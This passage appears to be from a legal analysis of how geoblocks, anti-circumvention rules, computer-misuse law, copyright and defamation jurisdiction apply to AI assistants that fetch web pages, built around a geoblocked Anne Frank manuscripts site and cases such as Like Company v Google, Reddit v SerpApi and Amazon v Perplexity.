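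The choice between machine and person may also decide which country's law applies, since the directive takes effect through national legislation. In the Netherlands, Article 29a of the Copyright Act makes knowing circumvention a civil wrong. If the circumvention happened where the server connected, a court would apply the Belgian equivalent, which protects barriers around copyrighted works. The manuscripts are in the public domain in Belgium, so the claim would probably fail. The Fonds therefore needs the court to find that the circumvention happened in the Netherlands, where the reader is.

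The Fonds has almost no circumvention case when the AI system answers from an index. If a crawler copied the page months earlier from a country where it was not blocked, no Dutch reader had yet asked for anything, so it would be hard to say that the crawler had circumvented a barrier on somebody's behalf. The Fonds could still object to the answer itself.

### The American rule

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work protected by US copyright. To circumvent means to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if access ordinarily requires applying some information, process or treatment with the owner's authority.

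In an American civil case, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant knew about the barrier, though a court may reduce the damages if the defendant had no reason to know. On this point, American law is harsher on an unwitting provider than the EU directive is.

The words "avoid" and "bypass" are broad enough to support the Fonds's reading. But in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal judge in New York held that a company did not circumvent anything by logging in to a rival's service with a password issued to someone else. The judge reasoned that it had bypassed the owner's permission but left the technical measure intact. This argument is even stronger for the Belgian server, which presents its own address. Other judges have disagreed with *I.M.S.*, including one in California who ruled in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010) that using a password without authorization can be circumvention.

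American copyright probably covers at least part of the manuscripts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, removed the Dutch text of the diary from one of its sites in 2016 because the American copyright lasts until 2042. But in the running example, a server in Belgium serves a reader in the Netherlands. American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States, and the fact that the provider has an American parent company might not be enough to overcome that presumption. Section 1201 would matter more if the reader were in Chicago.

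### The SearchGuard lawsuits

Two recent lawsuits include § 1201 claims against companies that collect web content for AI and other uses. Both concern SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep bots out of its search results through CAPTCHAs and small programs that run in the visitor's browser. SerpApi, a Texas company, collects those results automatically and sells them. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

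Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York in October 2025. It alleged that SerpApi's software got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity used it to take excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's results and feed them into its RAG system. Perplexity replied that it had merely bought data and that Reddit's theory depended on a "daisy chain" of steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

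The court let most of the DMCA claims proceed in the summer of 2026, for reasons set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The defendants had argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any human visitor can read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for the residents of a house. A geoblock also lets in some visitors and not others, so the comparison suggests that a geoblock can control access to a page even though anyone in Belgium can read it.

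The court also held that Reddit had plausibly accused Perplexity itself of circumventing SearchGuard, because Perplexity allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries. An AI company may therefore be directly liable even if it uses another company's tool to get past a barrier.

The case helps the Fonds less on what counts as circumvention. SerpApi allegedly relayed its requests through other computers and gave false information about the software making them. A fetcher that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User and connects from a published OpenAI address gives no false information about anything the site checks, although the site draws a wrong conclusion about the reader.

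Google has done worse with its own suit against SerpApi, filed in California in December 2025. SerpApi argued that Congress meant § 1201 for "encrypted software and scrambled DVDs", according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on narrower grounds on July 20, 2026. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* reports that she permanently rejected the claims about search results that contain no copyrighted content. For results that do contain copyrighted material, such as licensed images, she found that Google had not plausibly alleged that the copyright owners authorized SearchGuard to protect it.

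Google amended its complaint in August to add terms from its licensing deals. According to Search Engine Journal, one deal requires commercially reasonable efforts to protect the licensed content from outside access. The new terms did not satisfy the judge, who dismissed the case again on November 9. She did not declare scraping lawful, as Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, and she gave Google until November 30 to try again, after which the dismissal would become final. In New York, Reddit had succeeded on the same issue because it described specific terms in its agreement with Google, including duties to guard against unauthorized access.

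The authorization requirement would be a problem for any American claim over the manuscripts site, because the publishers put up their geoblock without the Fonds's authority. A streaming service whose film licenses require it to block other countries would not have this problem. Section 1201 is therefore a greater risk for an assistant that retrieves licensed entertainment than for one that reads a public-domain archive.

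### Entering a computer without permission

Computer-misuse laws protect computers rather than the works stored on them, so a website's operator can invoke them even if nothing on the site is under copyright. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorization, and obtains information from it. It allows prosecutions and civil claims.

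The leading case on IP blocks is *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013). 3Taps copied listings from Craigslist, the classified advertising site, and republished them. Craigslist sent a letter telling the company to stay away and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps continued by connecting from other addresses. It argued that a public website authorizes everyone to visit. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss Craigslist's claim, reasoning that Craigslist could withdraw its general permission from one visitor and had done so clearly. 3Taps later settled.

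The case is an uncertain guide to geoblocks. 3Taps had received a personal warning and knew the block was meant for it. Nobody has told the assistant's provider to stay away from the manuscripts site, and the site accepts the server's real address.

Later rulings have also narrowed the statute. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person allowed to use a computer violates the statute by entering areas that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not by looking up permitted information for a bad reason. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles to analyze them for employers. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop and had taken steps to block it, much as Craigslist had done with 3Taps, but the court concluded that copying pages open to the general public is probably not access "without authorization".

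That did not make hiQ's conduct lawful in every respect. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended when both sides agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

A geoblocked page falls somewhere between the public profiles in *hiQ* and the restricted files in *Van Buren*. For example, a page might be open to anyone in Belgium without a password but blocked in the Netherlands for anyone without a workaround. The page looks public from a server in Belgium, so fetching it from there would probably be protected under *hiQ*.

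#### An agent with the user's permission

In 2016 the Ninth Circuit also held that Facebook could revoke a company's access to its site even though users had permitted that access. The company, Power Ventures, ran a website that collected people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook users voluntarily gave it their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving Facebook's letter.

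Amazon relied on that case when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, the browser with a built-in assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep Perplexity's AI products out of the store, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. In her view, a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026).

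The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. When a customer asks the assistant to find a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court held that it was therefore the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

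Amazon asked for a rehearing. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court, where Amazon can still pursue other legal theories. The appeals court noted that Amazon may regulate access through its terms of service.

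The ruling gives little protection to an assistant that fetches pages from its provider's server. Ropes & Gray warns that the result may differ for a system that contacts the website directly. In the running example, the Belgian server contacts the site directly, so the provider probably accessed it. The provider would have to argue in its defense that the site was open to it.

### When an agent clicks the box

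Suppose an agent running on the Belgian server clicks the manuscripts site's green box for the user in Amsterdam. Even if the click makes a false declaration, it is not in itself circumvention under EU law, because Article 6(1) protects only effective measures and the CJEU has held that the box is not effective. The site nevertheless warns that anyone who makes a false declaration is circumventing protection measures.

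American law might treat the click differently, because a visitor has to supply information to get in, which resembles the definition in § 1201. A claimant would again have to show that the copyright owner authorized the measure.

The declaration is true of the server but false of the user, so a provider that defends it as true must accept that the provider itself was the visitor. If the provider instead says the agent was only the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's assistant, then the user made a false statement, perhaps without ever seeing it.

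The click may matter most as evidence of what the provider had reason to know. An agent cannot easily find the green box without processing the list of permitted countries above it. If the provider's logs show that the system also had the user's Dutch location, the Fonds could use the logs to argue that the provider had reasonable grounds to know it was getting round the geoblock. A provider could reduce this risk by having the agent click the red box, or stop and ask, whenever it has reason to think the user is in a blocked country.

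Criminal liability is a more remote possibility. Under Article 138ab of the Dutch Criminal Code, a person can commit unlawful intrusion into a computer by assuming a false capacity. A prosecutor might argue that a Dutch user does this by telling an agent to claim to be in Belgium. Prosecution would be a severe response to somebody reading a free scholarly edition, and a court might doubt that a box anyone can click is the kind of barrier the offense protects.

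### How a geoblock differs from other barriers

Websites use several barriers that check different things, so a fetch that is unobjectionable under one barrier can be unlawful under another. Journalists and providers tend to discuss these barriers together. The table assumes a fetcher that gives its real name and runs on the provider's server.

| Barrier | What the site checks | What the fetcher ordinarily gets | The argument for circumvention |
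|---|---|---|---|
| Geoblock | Where the connection seems to come from | The page, if the server is in an open country | Depends on whose location counts and, in the EU, on knowledge |
| Paywall | Whether the visitor has paid or logged in | The free part of the page | Strong if the provider defeats the login to get the rest |
| Bot block | Whether the visitor is a person or an approved robot | A refusal, unless the site approves it | Strong if the fetcher poses as a person |
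| robots.txt | Nothing | The page | Weak |

The entry for robots.txt is based on a December 15, 2025 ruling in the publisher Ziff Davis's New York suit against OpenAI. According to Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, Judge Stein held that crawling a site in violation of its robots.txt file does not breach the DMCA's anti-circumvention rule. The result fits the definition in § 1201, because a robot needs no information or process to open a page that robots.txt disallows. Other claims survived, including one that ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright. A publisher may still be able to use an ignored robots.txt file as evidence that it objected to the crawling.

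Paywalls are the easiest barrier to classify. A subscription login admits particular people, so a provider without an account cannot plausibly claim that the publisher meant to let it in. If a subscriber's own browser opens the article and an assistant reads it there, the subscriber has not bypassed the paywall, though the publisher's terms may forbid sharing the text with an AI company. Unlawful access may also affect a provider's copyright position, since the Advocate General in *Like Company v Google* treated it as a relevant factor.

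The publisher and the provider would swap arguments if the barrier were a bot block instead of a geoblock. A bot block is meant to exclude automated visitors, so the publisher would argue that the visitor is the machine that connects, and the provider would argue that it is the person who asked the question. A provider facing both kinds of barrier in one lawsuit would find it difficult to argue that the visitor was the user for the bot block and the server for the geoblock.

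## Copyright in the answer the user reads

A provider that was free to fetch a page can still infringe copyright through the answer its model writes. Whether it does depends on how much of the author's own expression the answer contains and which country's copyright law applies.

### One diary, many copyrights

An author has a separate copyright in each country that protects the work. The Anne Frank Fonds, for example, has a Dutch copyright in parts of Anne Frank's manuscripts and an American one in at least some of the text, but its Belgian copyright has expired. The Berne Convention, the treaty through which most countries protect each other's authors, allows these differences. Under Article 5(2), the extent of protection depends on "the laws of the country where protection is claimed", and generally not on whether the author's own country still protects the work.

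Courts more often take that phrase to mean the country whose copyright the defendant allegedly infringed than the country whose court is hearing the case. The EU has adopted the first reading. Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation, which contains the EU's choice-of-law rules for most wrongs outside contract, selects the law of the country "for which" the claimant seeks protection. A Dutch judge could therefore apply Dutch law to a claim about the Fonds's Dutch copyright and Belgian law to a claim about copying in Belgium. Article 8(3) prevents the parties from agreeing on a different law, so a clause in a website's terms of use would not change which law applies.

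Under this rule, the copyright holder chooses the country whose law applies, but must then show that the defendant did something there that its copyright law restricts. Rome II does not specify how to locate an act that happens partly on a server and partly on a screen. Rosati notes that the Court of Justice has not fully explained how to apply the rule either, although in recent years it has seemed to favor targeting in intellectual property cases.

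### Where each act happens

Copyright law restricts particular acts, so a court would normally have to determine where each step of the assistant's work took place. In the running example, the provider makes its first copy when its server in Belgium receives the page. The Fonds has no Belgian right to assert against that copy.

If Belgian copyright still covered the text, the provider would probably rely on the EU exception for temporary copies. The exception covers copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, serve a lawful use and have no economic significance of their own. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspaper articles, searched them for its customers' keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The CJEU held that the printout was not transient, because it would last until someone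 threw it away. It also held that eleven words can be enough for copyright protection if they express the author's own intellectual creation. Page text that disappears from a model's input once the answer is finished is easier to call transient than the *Infopaq* printout. A cached copy is harder to defend, because the provider keeps it to serve later users.

The cache and the model may each be in another country. Suppose the Belgian server sends the text to a data center in Virginia, where the model writes the answer. The provider has made a copy in the United States, where the Dutch text is still under copyright, even though neither the user nor the website has any connection with the country. The provider could not count on *Cartoon Network*, which excused data held for barely a second, because it must hold the page while the model writes the answer, and often for the rest of the conversation.

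Delivering the answer involves both the sender's country and the user's. Under *Football Dataco*, the sending also takes place in the user's country if the provider targets people there. American courts have applied American copyright law when the viewer was in the United States, in *Spanski*, and when the sender was, in *National Football League v. PrimeTime 24* (2000). In *PrimeTime 24*, a company picked up football broadcasts in the United States and sent them by satellite to subscribers in Canada. If a model running in Virginia sends an answer to a user in Amsterdam, both Dutch and American law could apply to the delivery.

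The user faces less legal risk. In *Public Relations Consultants Association* (2014), the CJEU held that people do not need permission for the temporary copies their computers make while they read a web page. The court later refused to extend this to people who deliberately stream pirated films, but a person reading an assistant's summary would rarely know that it infringed copyright.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

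*Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the CJEU, concerns the answer as well as the fetch. Rijo (2026) recounts the facts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites that earn money from advertising. On July 21, 2023, one of them, which has no paywall, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton.

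Some time later, an unknown user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary in Hungarian of the site's article about the plan. The summary described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic meters of water. It also reported critics' fears for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic meters, so the invented figures did not even agree with each other.)

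Like Company sued Google Ireland in Hungary over Gemini's use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on the press publishers' right rather than copyright. The EU created this right in Article 15 of Directive 2019/790 to give publishers established in a member state control over how internet services use their publications online. The right lasts two years and does not cover links, "individual words or very short extracts", or private and non-commercial use by individuals. The Hungarian court asked the CJEU two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

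### One act or several?

Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar asked Google at the March 2026 hearing how Rome II applied to training in another country. Google replied that the governing law was Hungarian, because Like Company was claiming protection for Hungary, but that Hungarian law could not apply to training elsewhere. A court would have to analyze each act separately, and Hungarian law could apply to an answer without applying to the training behind it.

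Szpunar then suggested that a court deciding where the damage occurred might have to consider together all the acts that led to the infringement. He compared this to a book copied without permission in one country and distributed in another, and cited *Acacia*, a case about designs. Google objected that copying and distribution are separate acts under separate rights, and cited *Austro-Mechana*, in which the Court had analyzed the steps of cloud storage separately. Szpunar answered that *Austro-Mechana* was about private copying.

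*Acacia* is a weak guide to copyright because it concerned an EU-wide design right, which has its own rule in Article 8(2) of Rome II, whereas copyright is still a set of national rights. Guadamuz sides with Google for a different reason. He thinks the book analogy does not fit training, because in his view a trained model contains no copies as such. He prefers the analogy of a person who reads a copy in one country, then recites or summarizes it in another. He also points to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), in which Getty had dropped its English claim over training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

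For retrieval, though, the book analogy is more accurate than Guadamuz's traveler. The model has the page's words in its input while it writes, and the answer may reach the user seconds after the server made its copy. A model can still be likely to repeat wording from its input even if it "constructs text probabilistically", as Google's lawyer told the judges, according to the Courthouse News reporter Hong.

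In the Anne Frank example, treating the steps as one act in the Netherlands would bring the Belgian copy under Dutch law, and a Dutch court might then order the provider to stop fetching the manuscripts for Dutch users. If the steps are separate, the Belgian copy remains lawful, and the Fonds can enforce its Dutch rights only against what reaches Amsterdam. The second approach fits better with a system of national copyrights.

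### What the Advocate General proposed

In his opinion, delivered on November 3, 2026, Szpunar considered training and answers separately. He advised the Court not to answer the training questions. Nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers. He added that the EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data, generally permits training. He described some of his views on these hypothetical questions as provisional.

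Szpunar (2026), however, concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is an online use and that applying Article 15 to it is consistent with the principle of territoriality, under which a country's intellectual property rights apply only to acts within its borders. The connections with the EU were strong, since the publisher was Hungarian, the defendant was Irish and the user had asked for an answer in Hungarian. The case was also easier than the Anne Frank example because every member state has to protect press publishers, so moving a server from Hungary to Belgium would not take it to a country where the right had expired.

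Two factors determine whether retrieval infringes the publisher's reproduction right, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release on the opinion:

- **Access.** The provider may infringe if its chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective barrier against reading or extracting it, such as a paywall.
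- **Expression.** The provider may also infringe if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Either factor can be enough. The first explains why Szpunar would treat the technical copies made during retrieval as legally relevant in some circumstances and freely permitted in others. A provider that broke through a paywall could therefore infringe even if its answer gave only facts. This would not help the Fonds with the Belgian server, because there is no reproduction right in Belgium for the provider to infringe, however it got past the geoblock.

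Under the second factor, providers can repeat the facts in an article, because the right protects a publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on the news. But paraphrasing is not automatically safe, because an answer may change most of the words and still follow the article's way of telling the story closely enough to replace the article.

Szpunar set a higher threshold for the separate right of making an article available to the public. Under that threshold, the provider generally infringes the right if the article's expression is systematically recognizable in the chatbot's answers to questions about it. A single close copy might therefore infringe the reproduction right without being enough to establish that the provider made the article available to the public.

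#### When the provider is responsible

Under Szpunar's approach, the provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to prevent them credibly and effectively. How the provider designed and runs its service would matter much more than who issued the command, which was the main issue in *Cartoon Network*. A Munich court reached a compatible result in November 2025, when it held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts.

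A provider would have a reasonable defense if it limited long quotations, checked answers for copied passages and dealt with publishers' complaints, but a poor one if it advertised its assistant as a way to read articles without visiting the websites. Szpunar was considering measures against copying expression, so it is unclear whether the provider in the Anne Frank example would also need measures that account for the user's country.

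He rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to chatbots' use of their articles by leaving them open. Google uses the same robots to collect pages for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in Google's search results. A publisher might therefore leave its site open only because it wants readers.

Google may nevertheless win the Hungarian case. Szpunar thought that Google seemed to have suitable measures in place and that the dolphin summary did not appear to meet his test for infringement. His view of the summary is unsurprising, since much of what the user read was not in the article.

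The opinion does not bind the judges. AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reported that the Court usually follows such opinions and was expected to rule within about six months. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

### Objections to the case and to the opinion

The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky" and urged the Court, sitting as a Grand Chamber (the larger panel it uses for important cases), to be cautious. The scholars accepted that the publisher had a plausible complaint, but worried that a ruling on such uncertain facts could have far-reaching consequences. That concern is understandable, because the only example is a partly fictional summary, and the Court may set a test for copied expression without seeing much of it.

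*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study that lists Google as its funder, argues that RAG summaries fall outside Article 15 if they paraphrase content within "very short extracts". This argument would protect a one-line answer but is less convincing for a paragraph that follows an article from beginning to end. Szpunar's test deals with that case more directly because it depends on what the reader still needs from the original.

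His test also does not protect publishers from losing readers to answers that give only facts. A person who asks whether the singer has found a home for his dolphins may need only one fact and never open the article. The publisher loses a visit and the advertising income, but the provider has copied no protected expression. Szpunar accepts this because otherwise publishers would control facts. The test is narrower than the phrase "no longer needs the original" suggests, because it applies only when the answer replaces the article by copying its expression.

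Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes the opinion's economic reasoning. The paper counts 34 points that rest on claims about the market, of which 18 cite no source. The most important is that publishers will have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that a publisher that blocks the robots may lose much of its search traffic, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Szpunar himself mentioned the loss of search traffic when he rejected Google's argument about consent. Schrepel is right that this passage is in tension with the claim about bargaining power, although the tension affects the fairness of the result more than the distinction between facts and expression.

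Payment could also vary by country even where the right is the same. In Verfassungsblog (2025), a commentator on the case argued that the EU lacks coherent ways to pay copyright holders whose work AI companies use. Belgium has given its press publishers a procedure for negotiating with internet services under the supervision of a public authority. Companies including subsidiaries of Google and Meta have challenged the law. Szpunar advised on November 19, 2026 that EU law does not in principle prevent such a procedure, provided publishers can still refuse and neither side has to sign a contract.

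### From a news article to a diary

The press publishers' right does not apply to the manuscripts, because a diary is not a press publication. The Fonds would have to sue under ordinary copyright, where Szpunar's opinion would be persuasive but not directly applicable. Article 15 gives publishers the same reproduction right that authors have under Directive 2001/29, so a court could borrow his distinction between facts and expression, and possibly his test for when the provider is responsible.

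Copyright can be stricter than the press right. In *Mio* (2025), a case about furniture designs, the CJEU held that a court should ask whether the later product recognizably reproduces creative elements of the protected work, and did not require the copy to replace the original. The provider could therefore infringe the Fonds's copyright by reproducing one distinctive passage, even though the reader would still want the book.

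### Are Dutch users a public the assistant newly reaches?

Google argued in *Like Company* that Gemini's answers reached no "new public" because the articles were already open to everyone online, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. The argument comes from the cases on links and is doubtful even for open websites. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil downloaded a photograph of Córdoba from a travel site for a presentation, which the school then put on its own website. The CJEU held that the school needed the photographer's permission, partly because its copy would stay online even if the original disappeared. A provider that puts a passage into an answer is more like the school than like someone who posts a link.

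Szpunar has since taken a similar view of press articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarizes his advice in *Streamz*, the challenge to the Belgian law. He considers an internet service's reuse of an article the publisher has already put online to be an autonomous act that falls within the publisher's exclusive right.

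Google's argument would be even weaker for the manuscripts. The geoblock excluded the Dutch from the original public, and under *VG Bild-Kunst* giving them access can require permission. The Fonds may not need this reasoning, because courts use the idea of a new public to help decide how far a copyright holder's earlier consent extends, and the Fonds never consented to the online edition.

It is harder to decide whether an answer reaches a public, because the provider writes each answer for one person. In *TVCatchup* (2013), a company streamed British television over the internet through a separate connection to each viewer, and the CJEU held that the viewers could still form a public. But everyone who chose a channel on TVCatchup received the same program, whereas an assistant may quote an entry to one user and describe it in a sentence to another.

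Szpunar's requirement that the expression be systematically recognizable is a sensible way to deal with this variation. The Fonds could ask the assistant about the protected passages many times from Dutch connections, using the sort of questions ordinary readers ask. If the answers regularly contained Anne Frank's wording, the provider would be making the text available to any Dutch user who asked. If only one answer in a thousand did, the Fonds would have a better claim for reproduction than for communication to the public.

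That would make the place of reproduction important again. The provider could say that it generated the sentence on a server in Belgium, where the diary is free to copy, and only displayed it in Amsterdam. The Fonds would reply that a copy also appeared on the user's device. A Dutch court would then have to decide whether the provider or the user made that second copy, and whether the temporary-copies exception covers it. The Fonds therefore has good reason to prove a pattern of answers that counts as communication in the Netherlands, because the provider's choice of server would protect it much less against that claim.

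### Three answers for the Dutch user

Suppose the user asks what Anne Frank wrote about her mother, and the assistant relies on entries that are still under copyright in the Netherlands. In the table, each country's law applies to an answer with a sufficient connection to that country. The connection to the Netherlands is the delivery to Amsterdam, and the connection to Belgium is the work done on the server. American law becomes relevant if the model runs in Virginia.

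| Answer | Dutch law | Belgian law | American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary of facts | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Close paraphrase of an entry | Probably infringes | Lawful | May infringe, subject to fair use |
| Several entries quoted in full | Almost certainly infringes | Lawful | Probably infringes |

#### A short summary

The assistant might reply that Anne was often angry with her mother, found her cold, and later regretted some of what she had written. This reports what the diary contains without reproducing how she expressed it. Dutch and Belgian law follow the same EU principle that copyright protects expression, and the US Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that nobody can own facts. The answer would therefore be lawful under all three countries' copyright laws, and the court would not need to choose between them. A large share of assistants' answers may be of this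 kind.

Copying the entries to produce the answer could still cause legal difficulty. If the model ran in Virginia, the provider would have copied the complete entries there to produce its two sentences. It would need a fair use defense, which would be fairly strong because the user received so little. Running the model on a server in Belgium would avoid the issue.

#### A close paraphrase

The assistant might instead retell an entry sentence by sentence, changing the words but keeping Anne Frank's comparisons and the order of her thoughts. Under Article 13 of the Dutch Copyright Act, reproduction includes an adaptation that is not a new, original work. Together with the test in *Mio*, this gives the Fonds a good argument that the retelling is still a reproduction. The argument would be weaker for a passage that only lists what the family ate.

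In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered English abstracts of Japanese business news that a company was selling. It held that most of the abstracts before it infringed copyright because they followed the articles' content and structure so closely that they were almost translations. In November 2025 a New York judge let publishers pursue a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere's models infringed copyright by serving as substitutes for their articles. A provider could argue fair use, which depends on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A paraphrase that explains a difficult entry to a student is easier to defend as fair use than one that saves somebody from buying the book.

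#### Long quotations

Copying several entries of Anne Frank's diary word for word would infringe Dutch copyright unless the quotation exception applied. EU law allows quotations from lawfully published works for purposes such as criticism or review, if the person quoting names the source where possible and takes no more than the purpose requires. Under the CJEU's ruling in *Pelham* (2019), that person must also intend some kind of "dialogue" with the work. The exception could cover two sentences quoted to support a point about Anne's relationship with her mother, but it would not cover ten pages copied for someone who asked to read the diary.

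American law is less predictable because it sets no fixed number of words that people may quote. In *Harper & Row* (1985), *The Nation* had printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoirs. The Supreme Court rejected the magazine's fair use defense, partly because the book was still unpublished and partly because the magazine had taken the memoirs' most important passages. The diary has been in print since 1947, so quoting it is easier to justify, but reproducing several complete entries without commentary would probably not be fair use.

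For Anne Frank's own text, Belgian law allows all three answers. But a scholarly edition may also include new introductions and notes, which have their own copyright in both Belgium and the Netherlands. An assistant that copied an editor's explanation could therefore infringe copyright in both countries, even though Belgian law allows it to quote the diary.

The same long quotation can therefore be lawful for a reader in Antwerp and unlawful for one in Amsterdam. A provider could give both readers the short summary without checking where they are. It would need to know a reader's country only before providing a close paraphrase or a long quotation.

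## Defamation, personal data and delisted pages

A short factual summary is the safest answer under copyright law, but it can be the most harmful to the person it describes. If an assistant attributes one doctor's criminal conviction to another, that single sentence can end the second doctor's career, and it doesn't help the provider that the wording wasn't copied from a source.

The person described in such a case may live in yet another country, with no link to the user, the server or the source site. A user in Amsterdam could ask about a surgeon in Munich and get an answer from a page that a server in Belgium fetched. In a copyright case, a court looks for where somebody copied or delivered the work, but defamation law protects reputation, so the court looks for where people came to think less of the claimant.

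### Gutnick and the servers in New Jersey

The best-known case on where an online libel occurs is the High Court of Australia's *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002). In October 2000, Dow Jones published an article called "Unholy Gains" on the website of its financial magazine *Barron's*. Joseph Gutnick, who lived and had his business headquarters in Victoria, Australia, said the article portrayed him as a money launderer. Dow Jones had loaded the article onto six servers in New Jersey and argued that it was published there, so New Jersey law should govern the dispute.

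Dow Jones wanted a general rule that online publishers need to follow only the law of the place where they keep their servers, unless that place is "adventitious or opportunistic". Otherwise, it said, they would have to consider the law of every country on earth. The judges thought the rule was less certain than it sounded. A publisher might choose a country where servers are cheap to run, or keep servers in two countries as a precaution, and lawyers could argue about whether either choice was opportunistic. Readers also couldn't tell which server had sent them a page, and users of AI assistants have the same problem today.

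The court described publication as a "bilateral act", in which a publisher makes words available and somebody else is able to understand them. The words harm nobody until then. A reader can understand a web page only once it reaches their computer, so the wrong ordinarily happens where they download it, provided that the claimant has a reputation there. Gutnick had limited his claim to his reputation in Victoria and promised not to sue elsewhere, so Victorian law applied.

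The judges considered the objection that publishers would have to take account of the law of every country on earth. They replied that publishers need to be able to predict which laws apply to them, but that this does not mean only one law should apply. They thought a publisher could nearly always predict the applicable laws by considering whom the article was about. An editor who knows that Gutnick lives in Melbourne can do this easily. An AI provider learns whom an answer will be about only when the user asks, but its system then has the person's name and often a page that gives their home town.

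Under *Gutnick*, fetching the page would not itself harm anyone's reputation, because no one reads it on the Belgian server. The harm starts when the user reads the answer, so the server's location hardly matters in defamation, although it is central to a claim about copying.

### The claimant's centre of interests

The CJEU gave more weight to the claimant's location in *eDate Advertising* (2011), which joined two cases. In one, a man convicted in Germany of murdering an actor sued an Austrian company over an old report on its website that named him. In the other, the French actor Olivier Martinez and his father sued a British newspaper in Paris over an online story about the son's relationship with the singer Kylie Minogue.

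The CJEU held that people who claim they were defamed online can sue for all the harm they suffer in the EU, either where the publisher is established or where they have their "centre of interests". This is usually where they live, though their work can place it in another member state. They can also sue in any member state where people can open the page, but only for the harm in that state. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), the Court applied the centre-of-interests rule to companies and held that only a court that can hear a claim for all the harm can order a publisher to correct or remove a page.

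The Court later added a protection for publishers. In *Mittelbayerischer Verlag* (2021), a Polish survivor of Auschwitz sued a German newspaper in Warsaw because its website had called Treblinka a Polish extermination camp. The Court held that he could not use his centre of interests to establish jurisdiction in Poland, because the article did not identify him as an individual and the newspaper could not have predicted a claim from him. This defense would rarely apply when an assistant answers a question about a named person.

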